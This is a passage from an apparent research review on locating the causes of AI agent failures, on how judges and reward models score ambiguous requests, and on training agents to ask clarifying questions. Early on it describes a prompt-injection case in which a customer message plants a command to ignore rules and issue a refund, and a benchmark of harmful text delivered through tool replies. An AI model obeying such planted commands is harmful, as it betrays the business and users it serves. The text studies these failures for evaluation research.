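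Counting labels across many runs does not solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined an agent-safety benchmark in which harmful text reaches the agent through either a reply from an online service or local material such as a file. Service replies accounted for 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but the benchmark's designers had also put the harmful text in service replies in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with service replies as with local material. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show whether service replies are more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

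Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested transcript labels by experiment. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and selected 47 failed runs. For each one, they rebuilt the project as it stood at various steps, let the agent continue many times from each of those steps, and recorded how often it succeeded. If *V* is the agent's chance of success from a given point, then

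drop at a step = *V* before the step − *V* after the step

A step that caused the failure should show a drop. Four language models read the transcripts and gave 188 answers about where the first mistake occurred. In 26 answers they found no mistake. In the other 162 they named a step, but 107 of those steps (66%) showed no drop, and only seven answers named the step with the largest drop. Two of the four models also reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs.

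The steps without a drop may still contain real mistakes. Some estimates used only 16 reruns on each side of a step, so random variation could easily hide a true drop of five or ten points. The method also compares each action with what the same agent usually does. If an agent makes the same mistake nearly every time, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and hardly falls afterwards.

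But the measured values were more useful to a developer deciding when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting where their measurements indicated would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had named would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

### Redoing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model redo that step, and lets the agent continue to the end. The tool repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome still occurs.

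In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted command to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent obeys such a command half the time, regardless of how it looked up the order. With these invented numbers, the replays would give:

| Step redone | What the agent does again | Runs ending in a bad refund |
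|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Everything, including the decision | 50% |
| Decide to refund | The decision and everything after it | 50% |
| Issue the refund | The refund and the confirmation | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | Only the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup seems as responsible for the failure as the decision, although there was nothing wrong with it, because redoing the lookup also gives the agent a second chance at the decision. The same is true of every step before the real error. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a second chance still makes a statistically reliable difference. In the example, that step is the decision, after which the result is settled.

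This rule selects the last step at which the run could still be saved, which may come long after the problem began. Its verdict can change with the number of reruns. Suppose the agent also checks its work at the end and catches a bad refund 10% of the time. With 20 reruns, that effect could look like noise, and the rule would select the decision. With 500 reruns, the effect would be clear, and the rule would select the final check.

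Some failures happen only when two errors occur together. Shah tested this with an invented three-step process that fails only if both of the first two steps go wrong. The published figures imply that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. After a run in which both went wrong, redoing the second step alone prevents the failure 70% of the time. Redoing the first step means redoing the second as well, which prevents the failure 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). Adding these effects would assign 161 percentage points of blame, although redoing the whole run prevents the failure only 91% of the time.

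Shah uses the averaged split to avoid this double counting. Keeping the first error in place raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30% if the agent redoes the second step, and from 30% to 100% if the second error stays too. The first error's share is the average of those increases:

(21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points

The second error gets the same share by symmetry. The tool estimated 44 and 45 points for the two errors and almost none for the harmless third step. Shah validated the tool only on invented processes like this one, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well the tool finds causes in real agents.

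### When one success is enough to assign blame

*CausalFlow*, a system described by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, corrects a step where Shah's tool would simply redo it. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to the step, and the system works out how the rest of the run would go after each. The step's responsibility score is:

- **1** if at least one correction leads to success
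- **0** if none does

A step is therefore held fully responsible if even one replacement succeeds, so a correction that works once in three attempts counts as much as one that works every time. Suppose a step was harmless, but the agent succeeds by luck on 20% of reruns. The chance that at least one of three reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half of all harmless steps would get the maximum score of 1. Bonagiri and colleagues report that in most repaired runs only one or two steps scored 1, which suggests that luck was less common in their tasks. But the score is not adjusted for how often an unchanged rerun would have succeeded.

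The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). On the two web-search benchmarks, the rest of the task was not run after a correction, and a language model predicted whether the correction would work. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these repairs by hand and found that 86% to 91% were correct.

The model that proposed corrections had access to the right answer, although its prompt told it not to use the answer directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one of the web-search benchmarks and by 6 on the other. Access to the answer is a particular problem when the instruction may be at fault, because the model can add whatever the user left out. For example, a corrected database query for the request for "quick" pit stops could include the missing time limit and succeed. The agent's original query would then get all the blame for the failure,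 even though nobody had given the agent that limit.

### The cause these replays leave out

These methods look for a faulty step in the agent's work and leave the user's instruction unchanged, so they can never find the instruction at fault. Shah's tool can edit the text an agent sees, but it calculates blame scores only by rerunning the agent's own steps. Deleting the planted command from the customer's message might well prevent every bad refund, yet the tool assigns all the blame to the agent's decision.

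The limitation is easiest to see in the way Shen and colleagues divide responsibility within a run:

share of a step = drop at that step ÷ chance of success at the start

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success when it starts. The chance falls to 15% when it misreads a file and to zero when it makes a bad edit. The misreading gets 45/60, or 75%, of the responsibility, and the edit gets 15/60, or 25%. In a failed run these shares always add up to 100%, so the instruction gets none. If a clearer instruction would have given the agent a 90% chance at the start, the vague wording lowered the chance by 30 points, but the calculation omits that loss because it happened before the first step.

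If an instruction is so poor that every run fails, the starting chance of success is zero, and no step can lower it further. Shen and colleagues call a task "doomed" if its starting chance is one in eight or less, and say it has nothing to locate. In their experiment, the agent failed 28 of the 150 tasks all eight times. Many of those were probably too hard for the agent, but the audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that others had missing requirements or unfair tests. The study therefore excludes the tasks whose instructions are most likely to be at fault.

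An instruction can also cause a failure by leading the agent to make the same wrong assumption in almost every run. The agent's chance of success would then be low from the start and would barely fall when it made the assumption. A habitual mistake would produce the same pattern, so telling the two apart requires changing the wording and running the task again.

### Changing the procedure, the model and the tools

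*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for part of the instruction. The system, also called CARE, is for improving the customer-service agent of a food-delivery platform operating in seven regions. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, CARE-31B, and to keep training that model on its mistakes, so it needed to know which mistakes were the model's. If a tool returns the wrong order and the company trains the model on the resulting failure, the model may learn to work around a broken tool.

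In CARE, an outside language model first confirms that a conversation went wrong, then looks for the cause. The possible causes are the model, the written procedure or prompt, the tools and surrounding software, a mistaken judge, and a technical fault such as a timeout. Where feasible, CARE replays the conversation while independently varying the model, the procedure and prompt, and the tools. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label. Only failures traced to the model become training data, and staff repair the other components.

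The written procedure counts as part of the instruction, so CARE can attribute a failure to the company's instructions. It does not vary the customer's message, so it can't measure how much a clearer request would have helped. This is a sensible choice for a company, which can rewrite its procedures but can't control how customers word their requests.

CARE also guards against the hindsight problem in CausalFlow by limiting the corrected replies it writes for training to what the agent could see at the time. Suppose a tool reported that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction can remove that unsupported claim, but it cannot add an order status that became known later.

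After five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed bad conversations in a fixed test of 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of cases handled successfully rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.1%, but stayed below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. In live use, customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.47).

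These results support the training process as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence that CARE attributed failures to the right component. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate the attributions were, and they do not include a comparison with a model trained on failures that were not first sorted by cause.

### One case as a sequence of replays

One of their published cases shows how hard the sorting can be. A customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and told the agent it was from Merchant A. The agent looked up and reported on an order from Merchant B that had been delivered three days earlier. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but displayed the Merchant B order again. The customer clicked to confirm that order, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human before the agent had checked the right one.

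The tool that identifies the customer's order had returned the Merchant B order each time. But the company's procedure also says that if a customer rejects an order, the agent must ask for the right one and must not reuse the old result. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and publish no replays of this case. An investigator could separate the possibilities with the following replays, each starting just before the agent's first wrong lookup:

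| What changes | What it would mean if the agent now handled the right order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The original failure was partly chance |
| The tool returns no order | The tool's wrong answer contributed |
| A different model takes over | A better model could have noticed the mismatch |
| The procedure says to compare the merchant's name with the customer's message | The original procedure lacked a useful check |
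| The tool and the procedure both change | If neither change worked alone, both needed fixing |

Each replay would need many repetitions, with everything not mentioned in its row restored to its original setting. If changing the tool and changing the model each prevented the failure on its own, "multi-cause" would be the right label. The company might still fix the tool first, since a wrong order could mislead any model.

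The agent's second mistake needs a separate set of replays, starting after the customer's correction. By then the procedure explicitly covered the situation, so an agent that displays the rejected order again has broken a clear rule, even if the tool made the error more likely.

If the agent asks a new question in any of these replays, the customer's recorded replies no longer fit the conversation, so a simulated customer has to take over. CARE has such a simulator for its tests, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely it matches real conversations.

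### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

A replay can support a claim about a failed run only if it starts from the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily this goes wrong, using a scripted agent so that no language model could add variation. The agent ran in an environment where tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. They saved snapshots at 24 points and compared hashes, short codes calculated from the saved data, to confirm that the restored copies were identical. They then made five copies of each snapshot and let the script continue from each copy.

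The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The difference came from the random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. A computer usually takes such numbers from a sequence fixed by a starting value, called a seed. The live run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how much, so each copy started the sequence again from the beginning. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures, but at different moments from the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the sequence and restored it with the snapshot, the replays matched the live run in all 24 cases at both failure rates.

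Agreement between copies is therefore poor evidence that any of them reproduces the original. The final grade would not have revealed the problem either, because the script kept retrying failed tools and the grade never changed. The unchanged grade also limits what the experiment shows about blame. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change how a real model behaves, and a real model might give up after a failed call or try another approach.

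Real models add randomness that a developer often can't save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeat calls reproduced the earlier answer, while all 34 did with a model on a system they controlled. With a hosted model, an investigator may have to compare success rates over many reruns instead of recreating the exact run.

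Shen and colleagues used a stricter check than most. They repeated every recorded command, compared its output and the resulting state of the project with the original, and dropped any run that did not match. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. The check makes the remaining replays more trustworthy, but it excludes runs with unpredictable tools, and those runs may fail for different reasons.

### What a replay must report

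To blame a failure on one factor, a grader needs to compare reruns that correct that factor with reruns that change nothing. Suppose the corrected version succeeds in one of three attempts and the unchanged version in none of three. If the correction made no difference, a single success among the six runs would fall in the corrected group half the time. Four successes in eight corrected runs against none in eight unchanged runs would be much stronger evidence, because all four would fall in the corrected group only about 4% of the time if the correction made no difference. The unchanged reruns also need to match the original run, either step by step or in their overall success rate.

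The report should give the exact change, who or what wrote it, and whether it contained information the agent could not have had. It should also say whether the rest of the task actually ran or a model predicted the ending. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the change fixed a mistake or gave the agent the answer.

Replays that change only the agent's steps can compare those steps with each other, but they can't show that the agent was at fault and the user was not. That requires changing the instruction as well, both alone and together with the agent, because the two can interact. Eight reruns of each of the four combinations of original or changed instruction and original or changed agent would be enough to detect a large effect. That would take 32 reruns, whereas Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 per failed run to find the decisive step.

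A successful replay shows that a change would have been enough to prevent the failure, but not who should have made it. In the checkout example, adding "charge each order only once" to the instruction would probably prevent the double charges. Making the agent read the request logs before it writes any code might also prevent them. If both replays succeeded, the blame would still depend on what the instruction writer and the agent could each reasonably have known.

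## How judges and reward models score answers to unclear requests

When no automatic test exists for a replay or benchmark run, a person or an LLM judge often grades it by comparing two answers and picking the better one. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), an LLM judge usually sees only the answer and whatever context the evaluator supplies. If the request was unclear and the context doesn't clarify it, graders have to guess who asked and why, and their guesses may differ.

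*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives "What is a transformer?" as an example of an ambiguous question. It might be asked by someone repairing a power supply or someone reading about language models. A grader who imagines the repairer will prefer an answer about coils and voltage, while one who imagines the reader will prefer an answer about neural networks. Neither grader is wrong, but the usual ways of combining their votes don't record that they interpreted the question differently. A majority vote discards the minority preference as noise, and an average treats the split as evidence about answer quality.

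### How a split becomes a middling score

Many reward models learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer one score and uses the same curve as item response theory:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances of winning fit the graders' choices as closely as possible.

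Suppose graders compare three answers to the transformer question. One explains the electrical device well, one explains the neural network well, and the third defines both in a sentence each. Graders who imagine the repairer asking rank the electrical answer first, the short answer second and the neural network answer last. The other graders rank the answers in the opposite order.

If the graders divide equally, every pair of answers splits 50–50 and all three get the same score. The scores then don't distinguish an answer that is ideal for half the users from one that is mediocre for everyone. If 60% of graders picture the repairer, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for the electrical answer, 0 for the short one and −0.27 for the neural network answer, so the short answer outranks the one that 40% of users wanted most.

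This happens when the model learns from every individual vote. But developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as a unanimous one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models tend to favour one answer clearly even when people disagree. One of their models, trained on combined ratings from a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when graders agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when graders strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every vote did not fix this. A likely reason is that a reward model has few votes on any one prompt and relies on general features, such as length, that can favour one answer even when graders disagree about what the prompt means.

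LLM judges behaved similarly. On one dataset, the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 76.0% of the pairs where they strongly disagreed.

### How often the request is to blame

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets in which several people had compared or rated the same answers. Graders disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where the preferences were only slight. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Task underspecification, meaning that the two answers addressed different valid readings of the prompt, contributed to 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.

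One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer was a first-person introduction from a robust, scalable server, while the other was a command prompt ready for input.

Multiplying these shares suggests that different readings of the request contribute to disagreement on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The estimate is rough because the hand-labelled samples were small and a disagreement could have several causes. It may also be too low because Zhang and colleagues class verbosity, the most common cause at 38% and 44%, as a matter of style. A user who needs a two-line answer but doesn't say so has left out a requirement, and Malaviya and colleagues count length, level of detail and the user's expertise as missing context.

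LLM judges also tend to give lower scores to responses that ask for clarification. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to underspecified prompts out of 10, those that covered several readings averaged 8.48 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, they found six unclear prompts that one model had answered with a question, and that model lost five of the six comparisons. When a chat ends after one reply, an answer covering both readings may well be more useful than a question. But an agent about to book a table for "next Friday" can't cover both readings as easily, and a judge with this preference would mark it down for checking the date.

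### Giving graders the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether context would settle such disagreements. They took 1,881 questions that three language models all labeled too unclear to answer well, and had the models write follow-up questions with possible answers as context. For example, the context added to "Is coffee good for you?" might be that the user has hypertension. Each question had about nine of these details.

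They then compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings: nobody saw the context, only the graders saw it, or both the chatbots and the graders saw it. Three people graded each comparison on 100 questions per pair, and five LLM judges graded the full set. The table gives the first model's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the second model won more often:

| Models compared | Graders | No context | Graders only | Chatbots and graders |
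|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | +16 | −6 | +28 |

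The study is known for showing that context can reverse a ranking, but the results differ between human and LLM judges. When only the graders saw the context, so that the answers stayed the same, LLM judges reversed two of the three rankings and broke a virtual tie in the third, while people kept the same favourite every time. People reversed two rankings only when the chatbots also had the context, which changed the answers being graded. Each human figure is based on at most 100 questions, so a 10-point lead could be chance, and a smaller effect on people remains possible.

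Context also made graders agree more. The average share of graders who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 11 percentage points for LLM judges and 3 to 9 for people, though only one of the human increases was statistically significant. Without context, that share was 64% to 73% for LLM judges and 66% to 71% for people, which is about what chance would predict. Five judges flipping coins would average 69%, and three people doing the same would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. Agreement was this low partly because Malaviya and colleagues had chosen chatbots of similar quality.

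The new rankings are not necessarily more correct, because language models invented the context and the rankings therefore describe how well the chatbots serve invented users. In a check of 154 questions, people considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important, so about a quarter of the details may have led judges to check for something irrelevant.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six reward models with descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. Adding either description improved the models' accuracy by 12.11% overall. Models that worked as LLM judges gained more from the values description, while those that only output a score did better with the style description.

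### What explicit rewrites measure

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, gave the answering model clearer requests and kept the grading the same. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities, such as "How do I remove this?" with a photograph of a ceiling fitting. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the user had left implicit, and three people checked the rewrites. A judge scored the answers to both versions of each question against the same checklist of one to five items, which a language model had written from an answer in the original discussion.

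Six models scored 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points higher on the explicit versions of the questions. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the questions rather than the models' limited ability.

The comparison doesn't fully separate instruction quality from execution quality, because the rewrites also describe the pictures. One user asked whether there were more "baby dragons" than the three in a screenshot, and the rewrite named the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest. The picture was part of the user's instruction, so recognising the game was part of the model's job, and the rewrite did it for the model. The rewriting prompt also let GPT-5.1 take names from the accepted answer, which could reveal part of the solution.

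Results with web search support the same conclusion. Without search, GPT-5 scored 9.6 points lower on the original questions than on the explicit versions. With search available for both, the gap fell to 4.1 points, so GPT-5 could evidently find much of the missing information itself. Choi and colleagues infer that search cannot make up for what users leave out, but they base this on a comparison in which only the original questions had search: GPT-5 scored 55.6% on those and 57.6% on the explicit versions without it.

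Choi and colleagues also filtered the 653 questions. They removed those that three strong models could already answer in their original wording, which favours questions whose wording causes trouble. They also removed questions that didn't need the picture or had several valid interpretations. The gap therefore measures the benefit of spelling out a question that has one accepted answer, and it is weak evidence about requests like the one about transformers. In an English pilot of 100 questions, the gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points, and GPT-5 Nano gained the least.

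The checklists can add requirements that the user never stated. One user asks where to buy a replacement for a skirting board their dog tore off, and one checklist item is whether the answer recommends searching online. A model that sensibly suggests a local hardware shop would lose marks, much as a coding agent fails a hidden test for an unstated detail. Scores from four LLM judges on a sample of answers correlated at 0.86 to 0.90, but judges can agree closely even when the checklist is too narrow.

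### MCP-Bench's two versions of a task

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 104 tasks that require outside tools, such as maps, medical calculators and research databases. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a detailed version of each task, then rewrote it as a vague, casual request without tool names or steps. The agent sees only the casual version and has no user to ask for clarification. The judge, also o4-mini by default, sees both versions.

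The judge's instructions conflict. They state that the agent's interpretation of the vague task "may differ but still be valid", but later require the judge to score task completion and tool selection against the precise version, "not the fuzzy task". A judge that follows the later rule has to mark down an agent for a valid interpretation that differs from the precise version.

That is fair if the rewriting only left out tool names and steps, because the agent has a list of tools and can work out which ones it needs, but not if it changed the goal. In one example from the rewriting prompt, a request to analyse the financial metrics of three companies becomes a question about which one "looks strongest right now". An agent could reasonably answer that with recent share prices, and would then lose marks for the missing metrics when graded against the precise version. The prompt also suggests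 softening exact values to phrases such as "around 150 or so", except where a calculation needs them.

Suppose a precise task has ten requirements and the casual version conveys eight. An agent that meets all eight has completed 80% of the precise task, so it scores about 8 out of 10 under the scoring guide. It loses the remaining points for requirements that o4-mini dropped in the rewrite, which the agent could have met only by luck.

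The published examples suggest that many tasks lose little detail. A request for a camping trip still includes the requirements to flag any day with more than a 50% chance of rain and to look for hotels within 20 km. Wang and colleagues also filtered the tasks for solvability and had people inspect them. But they report no control in which agents received the full details, so their results don't show how much of a low score comes from the missing ones. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models, scored 0.677 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. The shortfall could come from poor work, lost requirements or the judge's instruction to be extremely strict.

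Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the scores, since every agent gets the same vague task. Even so, the design could favour models that fill gaps in the task the way o4-mini would. The top three models all come from OpenAI, as o4-mini does, though they may have been the best anyway.

Besides adding that control, the benchmark's designers could have the judge sort the precise requirements into three groups: those the casual request states, those the agent could infer or look up, and those that appear nowhere. The judge would then score the agent only on the first two groups.

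### Three remedies and their costs

Showing the judge the context behind a request works best when that context is real, either recorded when the user makes the request or collected from them later. Invented context is easier to produce, but the judge then grades the answer for someone who may not exist. The judge also has to use the context it receives. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) gave 13 judges explanations of slang and events too recent for them to know, and their accuracy at spotting unsafe requests improved by about 10% on a standard measure. When given a different definition of "unsafe", however, the judges mostly kept applying their own. If the same holds outside safety, a judge may take in an unfamiliar fact about a user but still ignore an unusual preference.

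The scoring guide may also be unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a guide OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four judges disagreed substantially about privacy tasks, partly because people differ over which missing details matter. Showing the judges people's annotations for the same prompt reduced the disagreement and brought the verdicts closer to carefully checked labels, but this means paying for annotations on every prompt.

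Better agreement also doesn't guarantee better grading. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether the claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that preserved the meaning, but they changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, such as turning "may improve" into a firm claim.

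A judge can **score an answer against each reasonable reading** of a request without knowing which user asked. Malaviya and colleagues had a judge rate each of GPT-4o's ordinary answers separately for beginners, experts, children, pensioners and other groups. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users best. The judge's ratings correlated only loosely with people's, from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age.

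The number of possible interpretations of a request grows quickly as more details are left unspecified. For example, a request for a five-day tour of Switzerland could involve three possible budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of travel companion, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations. Varying one detail at a time needs only 11 ratings but doesn't show how the details interact.

The evaluator then has to combine the ratings, and the choice of rule can decide the winner. These scores for the transformer answers are invented:

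| Answer | Repairer | AI reader | Average | Best reading | Worst reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical device | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Both, briefly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The short answer has the higher average score, although a more realistic estimate of how many users want each meaning could change that. Scoring by the most favourable reading of the request is the fairest way to avoid blaming an agent for a sensible interpretation, but a lucky guess also gets full marks. Scoring by the least favourable reading is better when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a payment.

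**Marking the request as undecidable** keeps a misleading verdict out of the data. A tie would instead train a reward model to give the two answers similar scores, which produces the middling score again. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing prompts on which people are likely to disagree. They also trained reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. Given one pair of answers that divided graders and one that did not, their best models would pick out the divisive pair about 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

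This filter also removes clear requests. Of the 50 WildBench prompts it ranked as most divisive, only eight were underspecified, while 21 involved disagreement over whether the model should refuse. Directly asking an LLM judge to spot unclear requests may not work much better. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often detect that a question is ambiguous but answer as if it were clear, and retrieved background material can make them less likely to flag the ambiguity.

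Removing unclear requests, as benchmark makers did when they repaired coding tasks, also removes the chance to test how agents handle them. A judge that sees only the request and the answer may excuse too much. For example, it might call the checkout request undecidable because the user never said whether a timed-out payment could already have gone through. A judge with access to the request logs would find the completed charges and fail the agent for missing them. Before excusing an agent, the judge therefore needs access to whatever the agent could have checked, which makes each verdict slower and more expensive.

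## Training agents on requests with missing information

Blaming an agent for information missing from the request does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training changes the agent to suit the grader. Coding agents, for example, are usually rewarded for passing hidden tests. If those tests check for a requirement that was missing from the request, training penalizes the agent for the request's omission and changes how it handles later requests.

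### Comparing attempts at the same request

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each request several times and scores each attempt against the others. The score is called the advantage:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ spread of the group's rewards

The spread is the standard deviation. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

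Suppose a user asks for an export of last month's orders without saying whether the file should be CSV or JSON. Both formats are reasonable and nothing in the project favours either, but the hidden tests accept only CSV. If the model writes JSON in all eight attempts, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attempts waste computing time without teaching the model anything false.

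If four attempts produce CSV and four produce JSON, the average reward and standard deviation are both 0.5. The CSV attempts get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the JSON attempts get −1, although the work is equally good. The model becomes more likely to choose CSV next time, which helps if test writers generally prefer CSV and is noise if they don't. Either way, it is learning to guess which format the grader accepts. It can't learn to ask, because GRPO compares only behaviour that occurred, and none of the eight attempts asked.

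Coin-flip requests like this one also have the strongest influence on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when *k* of *n* attempts pass, the update scales with

√(*k*(*n* − *k*)) ÷ *n*

The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is 0.5 when four of eight attempts pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but an even split still has the most effect on training.

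Both halves of the illustration occur in real training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training coding agents. Two language models examined every check in the hidden tests. A check counted as faulty only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the task description. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had tests that rejected a correct fix. One test, for example, relied on a private method and a private setting that the description never named. The true share may be lower, because language models also decided whether each alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged demands and agreed that, for 33 of them, neither the description nor the project specified what the test required.

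Zhang and colleagues then followed 512 of the original tasks through training. Of the tasks that their 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had this fault. Like the eight JSON files, these tasks almost never changed the model. Only 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved had the fault, but those tasks supplied a fifth of all the groups the model learned from.

Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves. This removes faulty tasks that do little harm but keeps those it sometimes solves, which teach it to guess. In the experiment, discarding unsolved tasks did not improve scores. Training on audited tasks of similar difficulty raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The improvement came mainly from replacing faulty tasks, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description. As with the repaired benchmarks,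 a model trained this way is no longer penalized for missing information, but it also gets no practice in dealing with it.

### Putting a price on a question

To teach a model to ask questions, training must allow them and make them worthwhile. In another invented example, the model can ask which format the user wants, but asking lowers its reward by 0.1. In eight attempts, the model guesses correctly three times, guesses wrongly three times, and asks and succeeds twice. The average reward is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 8 = 0.6.

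| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three guess correctly | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.86 |
| Three guess wrongly | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.29 |
| Two ask and succeed | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.64 |

Before the division, asking earns +0.3 and guessing earns −0.1 on average, so training favours asking. A single lucky guess still earns more than asking, so the comparison works only with several attempts, which show how guessing turns out overall. The penalty for asking also sets a sensible limit, because guessing would earn more than asking if the model could guess correctly more than 90% of the time.

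In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained models in a game with nearly these rules. A shopper refers to an item, such as a jacket, and the model must name the right one from a list. The model can ask up to three questions about features such as brand or price, and loses 0.1 for each. It scores 1 for naming the right item and −1 for naming the wrong one. Because a program plays the shopper, the researchers know exactly how many questions each case needs.

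Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It scored an average of 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking. These figures overstate how badly it judged when to ask, because the prompt didn't say that the goal was to identify an item, and most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help with something else.

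The model did much better after it imitated an ideal player that knew the right item, and scored 0.938. Further training with GRPO made it worse at cases that needed several questions. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole attempt, so a useful question and a pointless one in the same successful attempt receive equal credit. In one of five training runs, the model mostly stopped asking second questions. Across the five runs, it asked exactly two questions and named the right item in 66% of the cases that needed two, down from 86% before GRPO.

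Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, separates the decision to ask from the wording of the question. A fixed model writes both a question and an answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. BACE scored 0.940, practically the same as imitation, but it learned from results and did not need an ideal player to copy during that stage. In over 99% of its decisions, it followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still possible. That rule would be harder for a coding agent to apply, because it has no list of everything the user might have meant.

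### CIGAsk: scoring a question by its answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give credit to each question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, released in September 2026, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps a fixed model find the right answer:

information gain = log *P*(right answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log *P*(right answer, given the conversation without it)

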